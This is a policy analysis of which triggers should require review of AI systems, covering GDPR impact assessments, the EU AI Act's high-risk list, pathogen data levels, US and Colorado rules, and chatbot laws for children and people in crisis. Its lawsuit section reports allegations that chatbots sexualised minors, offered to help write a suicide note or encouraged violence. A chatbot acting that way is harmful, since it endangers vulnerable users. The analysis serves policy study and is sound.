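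Regulators judge a company's claim that its model is anonymous on evidence the company supplies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to set up a procedure for assessing anonymity and to document the likelihood of extraction. This is sensible advice, but a company that wants to leave the GDPR's scope has little reason to search hard for leaks, and a weak attempt to extract data can make an unsafe model look safe. Regulators could guard against this by having independent testers attack the model before they accept the claim. Extraction methods also improve, so a model that resists today's attacks may fail against next year's.

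### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Two of its changes to the GDPR would affect when organisations must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The first proposed change concerns the definition of personal data, which is currently any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, compares the Commission's wording with the current law. Under the Commission's version, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

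Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. Under the proposed change, the records would not be personal data in the company's hands if it could not work out who the patients were, so it could train on them without a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

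The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, kept the current definition in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also added an amendment on pseudonymisation, the replacement of identifying details with codes. An earlier Council draft from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows how such an amendment might work. Under that draft, coded records could stop being identifiable for a recipient if suitable safeguards were in place, but they would count as identifiable again if the recipient passed them to someone who might have the means to identify people. The hospital's AI company might still avoid the DPIA under this wording, but it would need those safeguards and would lose the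 exemption if it shared the records with such a person.

The second change would replace the national lists of uses that need a DPIA with one EU-wide list, and would make a list of exempt uses, now optional, compulsory. It would also introduce a common template and method. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would draft the lists and the Commission would adopt them. The Council's June text let the EDPB publish the lists itself and gave the Commission a say only over the template. Both versions called for a review at least every three years.

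A single pair of lists would make the trigger easier to check, since a company operating in several countries would get one answer. Each entry would also have a larger effect. If the exempt list included training on public web text, that entry alone would remove nearly all language models from Article 35. EDRi (2026) warns that wider exemptions could shift risk assessment towards companies' internal processes. The group supports harmonised lists but would leave them to the national regulators, working through the EDPB.

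A separate provision would make it easier for companies to justify using personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that the Council's text would make such use automatically lawful. White describes the provision more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground while keeping safeguards. Article 35 would still apply on either reading, because a lawful reason to use data does not remove the duty to assess the risk.

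None of this is law yet. The Council had expected to agree its position in June, but a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, published by the trade association AAVIT. That same month, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely preserved existing safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council settled its position in October, but final negotiations could not begin until the whole Parliament had agreed on its own.

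### California's narrower rule

California's privacy regulator bases its trigger on the model's intended use. Under rules in force since 1 January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it processes personal information that it intends to use to train a tool that makes decisions about people in lending, housing, education, employment or health care with little or no human involvement. The rule also covers training for face recognition, emotion recognition and identity checks. Selling personal information or processing sensitive information can require an assessment too.

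An earlier draft would have covered tools capable of such uses, as well as generative models. The final rule depends instead on what the business intends. Almost any capable language model could rank job applicants, so the draft would have covered most of them, while the final rule leaves out a developer with no such plans. To limit evasion, the regulator defined intention broadly, so that a business counts as intending the use if it permits others to use its tool for these decisions or advertises it for them.

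A language model trained on scraped pages would mostly fall outside the rule for another reason. California's law does not treat information that people have lawfully made public as personal information, whereas the GDPR protects personal data whether or not it is public. The library's model would also fall outside the rule, because late books are not a significant decision and a town library is not a business. California's rule is therefore more precise than Europe's but misses more cases. The business writes the assessment in both places. California requires businesses to send the regulator a summary and a signed attestation that they have done the assessment, and the regulator can demand the full document.

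### Where personal data fails as a trigger

Using personal data is a good trigger for reviewing privacy harm. It applies before training, when a team can still drop a source or remove names, and the team usually knows whether its data describes people. Outsiders find that harder to check because companies seldom publish their training sets.

A trigger based on personal data is close to useless for other dangers. A company could train a model to break into computers, using software code and records of security flaws but no personal data. A model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses would not use any either. Neither project would need a DPIA, though the town library's would. A chatbot with advanced hacking skills would need one if its developer had trained it on the web, but the assessment would deal mainly with the people in the training data and hardly at all with the computers the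 chatbot might attack.

### Sorting pathogen data by danger

Review could instead be required for data that gives a model a dangerous ability. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes this for biology. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it, and access becomes harder at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
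|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
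| BDL-4 | Which changes make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening of the user beforehand |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their code there, and only checked results could leave. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, the Board would review the most worrying cases, and scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants, so they would cover companies that the Common Rule doesn't. Because producing or requesting the data triggers review, the rules would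 also apply to a small team adjusting a small model, which a rule based on the size of the training run could miss.

### Does dangerous data make models more dangerous?

Some evidence suggests that leaving viral data out of training weakens a model's abilities with viruses. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, scored noticeably lower on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.

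Some of the researchers who propose the levels gave Evo 2 further training on human viruses, which had been missing from its training data. The model became better at predicting sequences that were not in its training data, and at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape immunity.

These results show that the data affects skill at prediction, but not that a model can design a pandemic virus, which would also have to work in a living body. Bloomfield and colleagues call the evidence early. The levels also assume that data on what a virus does, such as how well it binds to human cells, matters more than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If models can gain the most dangerous abilities from large amounts of BDL-1 data, the strictest controls are on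 the wrong data, and the levels would need revision.

### Objections to the levels

Open sharing speeds up science, and access committees can be slow and arbitrary. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained of waits of several months and unexplained refusals. To address this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and appeals, public money for a shared secure environment, and the removal of restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak. These measures would help, but the lowest controlled level, BDL-1, would still be very broad. It would include the data a botanist produces by sequencing a potato virus.

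The definitions are also hard to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policy on risky biology experiments for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", which they say leaves too much to local judgement. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They expect the Board to replace this phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. A laboratory could avoid a limit on quantity by splitting one dataset into several small ones.

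A more serious objection is that much of the data is already public and nobody can withdraw it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that outsiders can take a model whose developer avoided viral data and train it further on what is still online. The Evo 2 experiment demonstrated this, which is evidence both that the data matters and that a careful developer cannot protect a downloadable model while the data stays public. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced.

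The objection is strongest against BDL-1, since laboratories have been publishing viral sequences for decades. It is weaker against the top two levels, where useful data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. A rule could still keep much of that data off the open web if other countries with large biology laboratories adopt it too. A sensible government would begin with BDL-3 and BDL-4 and leave sequences alone until better experiments show how much they contribute. All the levels concern viruses, so even a complete system would not cover bacteria or toxins. The approach would be hard to extend to hacking, because a model can learn much of that skill from ordinary code, and restricting code would stop most of the software industry.

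## Can a list of high-risk uses decide which systems are reviewed?

California's training-data rule depends on what a business intends to do with its model. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the same idea to almost every kind of AI. It lists uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and a system intended for one of them counts as high-risk. The list works fairly well for software with one job, such as ranking job applicants, but badly for chatbots and agents, and it does not cover laboratory research.

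### Eight areas and an exhaustive list

Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics (recognising or classifying people by their faces, voices or other bodily features), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the particular uses it lists count as high-risk. In education, for instance, the listed uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education suits someone and watching for cheating. A harmful use that is missing from the list triggers no requirements under Annex III unless the Commission adds it. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, can count as high-risk by a separate route.

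Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", the use that its provider (usually the company that develops it) describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how providers should apply this test. The Commission took comments until 23 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

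Outsiders can check a system's intended purpose more easily than its training data, because a company has to tell customers what its product does. The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into use, which is early enough to protect the public but late for changing the design. Adding a human decision-maker doesn't change whether a use is on the list, so a tool for ranking job candidates has a listed purpose even if a manager makes every final choice.

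Some of the list's distinctions are odd. A system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores only companies is not. Software that searches recorded camera footage for a suspect's face is listed as biometric identification. Software that follows a person by their red scarf does not count as biometric, although it can also be used to track someone.

A system classed as high-risk is still allowed, but its provider has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and then assess whether it has met them. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently need a check by an outside body. In the other seven areas, the list mostly leads providers to review their own systems.

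### Four ways out

Some systems with a listed purpose pose little danger. Software that deletes duplicate job applications is part of recruitment, but it hardly affects who gets the job. Article 6(3) of the Act therefore lets a provider exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions, often called the filter. The Commission's draft gives examples of systems that qualify for the exemption and systems that don't.

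| Condition | Exempt | Still high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Flags contradictions in the finished work | Checks a decision and offers a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finds inconsistencies in officials' completed eligibility checks | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
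| It prepares for an assessment | Shows an official the law relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

All four conditions are meant to exempt only systems that do not materially influence the decision. The Commission wants providers to read them narrowly. However, nobody has to show separately that an exempt system is safe, and the draft allows for some remaining risk. The filter is therefore a proxy too. A legal search tool that fails to show the official a rule in the claimant's favour could change the result as much as a bad recommendation would, and it could still qualify as preparatory.

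A provider cannot use the filter for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. An employer's tool that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones might qualify under the third condition, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs system that uses container numbers and routes to predict which goods will break import rules does not profile anyone, because it evaluates the goods.

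The profiling rule removes an exemption but adds nothing to the list. The town library's model from the last section profiles borrowers when it predicts who will return books late, but that use isn't in Annex III, so the model is not high-risk. The rule may also apply less often than expected. When the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, mapped the AI systems that EU institutions use, the institutions reported little profiling among those that might fall under Annex III.

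The provider judges for itself whether the filter applies, but it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

### Systems split into parts

A company could try to keep a hiring tool off the list by dividing it into modules. One would extract qualifications from CVs, another would compare them with the job description, and a third would put the files in order. Each module might look procedural on its own.

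Under the Commission's draft, the provider has to assess the modules as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions towards a high-risk purpose. A part can remain exempt if it is separable and does not feed into the decision. For example, a module that archives applications after the job is filled would probably be exempt.

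This is a good rule for a company that builds all the parts, but it is harder to apply when an employer buys three modules from three companies and connects them, since none of the sellers may have intended the combination. An employer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this, but CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants the current draft to specify when an employer becomes the provider, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

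CDT Europe also argues that the draft's interpretation of several Annex III uses is too narrow. The group would include AI that gives students feedback during a course, which can affect their results as much as a final exam, and AI that administers tax credits. Both proposals would improve coverage, but the first would also bring in many more classroom tools.

### Why laboratory experiments fall outside

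The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. It applies to providers that place them on the EU market or put them into service there (consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a bank that builds its own hiring tool is covered even if it never sells the tool.

Article 2 excludes from the Act any system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The first exclusion does not protect a scientist who uses an ordinary commercial product in a study, because its developer did not build it solely for research. The second does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants.

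The Act comes close to prior review of an experiment only for real-world tests of Annex III systems. A provider testing outside a regulator's supervised scheme needs the market surveillance authority to approve its plan and generally needs participants' informed consent. The authority can refuse, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, in many cases the plan counts as approved. The 2026 amendments extended this kind of testing to AI in some regulated products.

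The Act requires no review of experiments that stay in the laboratory. A team can train a model to deceive its users, teach it to break into test computers, or measure how much it helps with virology, and none of this is a use on the list. The exclusions make sense for a law about products, because a ranking model that never ranks a real applicant cannot deprive anyone of a job, and a duty to classify every prototype would create a lot of paperwork for students. But this reasoning depends on harm beginning when people start to use the system. It does not hold for a model that someone steals from the laboratory, or one that causes damage during testing.

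### The 2026 delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems had appeared that month and the rest were still in development. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses also lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's own guidelines missed their 2 February deadline.

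The effects of the 16-month delay will outlast it, because the rules largely exempt systems already on the market when the duties begin. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cutoff can keep selling the same type and model with no new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with a hiring tool nearly ready in autumn 2027 therefore has good reason to sell a copy before December and to avoid significant design changes afterward.

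### How many systems are on the list?

Early evidence suggested that companies would struggle to tell whether their systems were high-risk under the EU AI Act. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 company systems under drafts of the law. Of these, 19 (18%) were clearly high-risk, 44 (42%) were clearly low-risk, 42 (40%) were unclear and one might have been prohibited. Results varied by department. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk, and seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

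Much of the doubt came from undefined terms. The researchers couldn't tell, for example, when recommending work to an employee became "task allocation", or whether a system that predicted breakdowns was a safety component of the machine it monitored. They expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, although EU officials thought most of these would turn out to be low-risk. The 40% is now out of date because the study examined drafts that the EU later changed. In particular, appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not account for the filter.

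A newer and larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, looked at 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model helped classify the uses from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, it rated 142 as high-risk (25.4%), 147 as subject only to lighter transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 as low-risk (48.3%). The institute finished the study before the Commission published its draft guidelines.

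The institute's figures do not support its conclusion that the Commission's estimate of high-risk AI was too low, at least for German startups. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, whereas the institute rated each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups averaged about four uses each. If a startup's uses were unrelated to one another, a quarter of startups would have a high-risk use even if only about 7% of all uses were high-risk. Uses within one company tend to be alike, so the true share is probably higher than 7%, but it could easily fall within the Commission's range.

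Misclassifying a system can do harm in either direction. The institute cites research for the Commission that put first-year compliance costs for a 50-person company with one product at €216,000 to €319,000. A small firm that wrongly decides its product is high-risk could spend the equivalent of several salaries on unnecessary compliance. If it wrongly decides the product is not high-risk, it could face penalties and, worse, sell an unsafe product.

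### Colorado's law and its repeal

Colorado adopted a similar trigger but dropped it before it took effect. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A business using such a system would have had to carry out an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. Developers and users would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Like the EU, Colorado exempted narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns in past decisions.

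Supporters of the law wanted to protect people who lose a job or a home because of a system they may not know about. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports backed the law and asked legislators to close its loopholes before it took effect. Assessing systems before they are used helps because a rejected tenant can rarely tell that software was biased, let alone prove it.

Critics thought the law's duties were too heavy and too vague. Governor Jared Polis signed it but published his reservations, including that it burdened AI companies and regulated discriminatory results even when no one intended them. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the Colorado law, arguing that it might push AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes. The law defined "substantial factor" broadly. Anything that assisted in the decision and could alter the result qualified,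 which could describe a chatbot's summary of a tenant's references.

Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026 and passed SB 26-189, which instead requires notice where a tool "materially influences" a decision. That phrase is close to the EU's test for the filter, so the new law changed the trigger less than it changed what the trigger requires. Notice tells people that a tool played a part, and they can then complain, but nobody has to examine the tool before it is used. This may be a reasonable trade-off when the trigger is vague, because mistakes about who must send a notice are far less serious than mistakes about who must write an assessment, but it gives up the chance to find a fault before it hurts someone. Because the 2024 law never applied, there is no record of how many faults its assessments would have found.

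### The US list for federal agencies

The US government uses a list for its own AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients and screening candidates for federal jobs. An agency can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but it must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

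For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements. The chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and small, time-limited pilots can be exempt. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

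The federal "principal basis" test is a higher bar than the EU's material influence test. If an official reads an AI summary of a benefits claim along with the full file before deciding, the summary might well count under the EU test but not the federal one. The federal rule also differs from the EU's approach because it is aimed at the system's user. An agency knows how it is using a chatbot, which the developer can only guess. But the memorandum binds only the government, so a private landlord or employer in the same position has no duty under it.

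### Chatbots and agents

Applying a list of high-risk uses requires knowing what a system is for, and a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses. Under the Commission's draft, the classification depends on how the provider presents the product. If its materials describe a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the chatbot is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the chatbot to shortlist job candidates. Clear limits in all the provider's materials can keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category.

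The draft's reading is stricter than many companies would expect. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places most commercial AI applications, including chatbots, under lighter transparency duties and says most pose only a low risk. Under the draft's reading, a chatbot would fall under those lighter duties only if its provider had ruled out the high-risk uses.

If providers allow the listed high-risk uses, a chatbot that mostly helps people write emails is subject to duties designed for hiring software. If they exclude those uses, they give up some advertising, but the chatbot can rank applicants as well as before, and some managers will still paste in 50 CVs and ask for the best five. Those managers' companies may then have become providers of a high-risk system without realising it. A rule that made employers check their own uses, as US agencies must, would address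 the risk more directly, but somebody would have to tell every small business about it.

Agents make this timing problem worse, because a user can give them a high-risk purpose after the provider has classified them. Suppose a company buys an office agent that can read email, open files and send messages, and an employee tells it to clear the recruitment inbox. The agent reads the applications, scores them and sends out rejections. The provider classified the product months earlier, when it was a general assistant. The Commission's rule on linked actions applies only if those actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, and here that purpose first arose from the employee's instruction.

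Annex III also has no entry for hacking or designing pathogens, the dangers that worry safety researchers most. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that helps run a water or electricity supply safely, so it would not cover a model able to attack a power company. Adding hacking to the list would do little good, because the list applies to a system's intended purpose, which excludes misuse, and few companies would market a system for hacking. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are identified partly by training compute.

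## Should reaching children or people in crisis trigger review?

A provider can't know everything people will do with a general chatbot, but it can find out roughly who uses it. A rule could therefore require review of any product likely to reach people who are easily harmed. This trigger can work for children if companies can't avoid it by not asking users' ages. It barely distinguishes between chatbots when applied to adults in crisis, because almost every popular chatbot has some among its users.

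### Protected groups in research ethics

The US regulations that contain the Common Rule have separate parts for three groups: pregnant women (together with fetuses and newborns), prisoners and children. An IRB reviewing research on prisoners must include a member who is a prisoner or can represent prisoners, and the study must be one of a few permitted kinds. For research on children, a parent usually has to give permission, and a child who is old enough has to agree too. If a study on children poses more than minimal risk, the IRB can approve it only on certain conditions, such as a prospect of direct benefit to the child.

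The group that participants belong to can also decide whether a study needs review at all. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments covers only adults, so a half-hour puzzle study with a chatbot might be exempt if the volunteers are 18 but need IRB review if they are 16.

Categories like these are easy to check, because researchers recruit their participants and can ask their ages. But they are crude, since they include a healthy pregnant lawyer and leave out a man whose wife died last week. The philosopher Florencia Luna argued in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009) that vulnerability is better understood as layers that circumstances add and remove than as a label attached to a population. The Common Rule partly allows for this by requiring boards to add safeguards for anyone vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, but that helps only once a study has reached a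 board.

### Vulnerability as a passing state

Someone in a suicidal crisis may have been well a month earlier and may be well a month later, so a registration form would not identify them. The company learns of the crisis, if at all, from the conversation.

EU law deals mostly with lasting vulnerability. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they seriously distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act defines disability as long-term impairment, so a short crisis in an otherwise healthy adult may not count, although a separate ban on manipulative techniques protects everyone. Neither ban requires anyone to review a product beforehand. A regulator has to show exploitation and actual or likely harm, and a chatbot that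 answers a desperate person badly may not be exploiting them.

### How many people in crisis use a chatbot?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares below into numbers of people, and the same calculation gives the third.

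| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total. OpenAI warns that conversations like these are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. The clinicians it asked to judge the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people may have opened it because they were already in distress.

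Even so, the estimates are enough to show that almost any successful consumer chatbot would need review if reaching people in crisis triggered it. At a rate of 0.15%, a chatbot with about 670 weekly users would have, on average, one user a week who shows signs of suicidal planning. The rate for a bank's customer service bot is surely lower, but nobody has published an estimate.

A company can instead try to identify the individuals, which it must do to respond to them, but many of the people it flags may not be in crisis. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would be in crisis, and the detector would find 1,350 of them. It would also flag 9,985 others, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Showing those 9,985 people a helpline number would do little harm, but calling the police on them would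 do a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

OpenAI says it consulted more than 170 clinicians and that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired replies by 65% to 80% in these areas. On a test about suicide and self-harm that was designed to be hard, the new model's replies met the company's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. These results are self-reported, since OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the test, but they show that a reviewer would have something concrete to measure before release.

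### What the lawsuits establish

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children.

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. His parents allege that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him. Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died by suicide in November 2023. Police analysed her phone and found logs in which Character.AI chatbots introduced sexual content she had not asked for. Both families settled with the company in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product caused the deaths.

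Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. NPR reports that the chatbot had offered to help write his suicide note. His family is suing OpenAI. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged him to commit mass violence before his suicide. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline.

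The deaths and the use of chatbots are not in doubt, and in Peralta's case the police also recovered what the chatbots wrote. But 75 lawsuits among hundreds of millions of users cannot show whether any of these people would have lived without a chatbot, because people who never used one also die by suicide. The cases still help in choosing a trigger. A rule limited to companion apps would have missed Raine and Gavalas, who used general assistants, and a rule limited to children would have missed Gavalas.

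### What controlled studies have found

Trials give a more mixed picture than the lawsuits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a 27-point scale. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial can't show whether Therabot worked better than other kinds of attention. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot.

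*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others, whichever version they had. However, the researchers did not randomise time spent, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended chat, which suggests that emotional topics may not be the main danger.

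Neither study included anyone under 18, so they provide little evidence about the effects on teenagers. They suggest that a well-supervised chatbot can help and that heavy use is a warning sign, so a reviewer could reasonably ask a company how it monitors for heavy use.

### The British test of who is likely to use a service

British law has two tests of whether children, meaning anyone under 18, are likely to use a company's service, even if the company doesn't want them to.

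The Children's Code, which the UK's privacy regulator has applied since 2021, covers online services that children are more likely than not to use. Companies that run these services must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that specifically considers children. They must then either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks or give every user the protections meant for children.

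The Online Safety Act has a more formal test, the children's access assessment. Ofcom's *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act* divides it into two stages.

1. The provider asks whether children can get into the service. It can answer no only if it has highly effective age checks, in which case it records that result and stops.
2. If children can get in, the provider asks whether the "child user condition" applies. The law firm Wiggin explains that it does if a significant number of the service's UK users are children, or if the service is of a kind likely to attract a significant number.

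If the condition applies, the provider must write a children's risk assessment and add safety measures. If it does not, the provider must record the evidence and check again at least once a year. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), a service that skips its first check counts as one that children are likely to use.

This is one of the better-designed triggers in the field. It applies to the product and not to each user, so companies can use surveys or traffic data to check whether they meet it. A company that does not know whether children use its product has to go through review. The Act gives no figure for "significant", which leaves room for argument, but a general chatbot with no age checks would have little chance of avoiding review at stage two.

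The test's weakness is that it applies only to search services and to services where users can encounter one another's content, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment tool*. It can cover a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share characters they have made, but it may not cover one that only talks privately with each user, however many children use it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties are separate from the children's access test.

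The provider writes the risk assessment itself. Ofcom can inspect it but does not have to approve it before children use the service. Most DPIAs work the same way.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) made California one of the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service.

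Some duties protect every user. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, operators can't let a chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service for anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. They also have to publish the protocol. This is a sensible approach because a crisis can be temporary, and nobody needs to know in advance who will have one. But a referral alone is a low standard, and Gemini met it in the Gavalas case if Google's account is right.

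Other duties apply only to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists three: telling the user that the chatbot is an AI, reminding the user to take a break every three hours, and limiting sexual material. An operator that never asks users' ages therefore has far fewer duties. According to a California Assembly analysis, injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives the law some force after an injury, but no outsider examines a chatbot before release.

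Other laws and bills have used different wording, which changes how easily a company can escape.

| Rule | When protections for children apply | Does it help a company not to ask ages? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Children can get in, and a significant number do or probably would | No |
| California's SB 243 | The operator "knows" the user is a minor | Yes |
| Hawaii's bill, as of March 2026 | The company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | Yes, unless other evidence makes the age obvious |
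| Arizona's bill, later vetoed | The minor has an account | Yes, for people who use it without an account |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill | Every chatbot has to check ages | Not allowed |

### State carve-outs and bills in Congress

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in late August 2026, and 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Many follow SB 243. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six state bills in March and found that five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exempt companies such as Meta and Google. NPR later found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. These exemptions fail the test of what a company gives up to avoid a rule, because a chatbot on a search page can talk to a lonely teenager as well as one with its own app.

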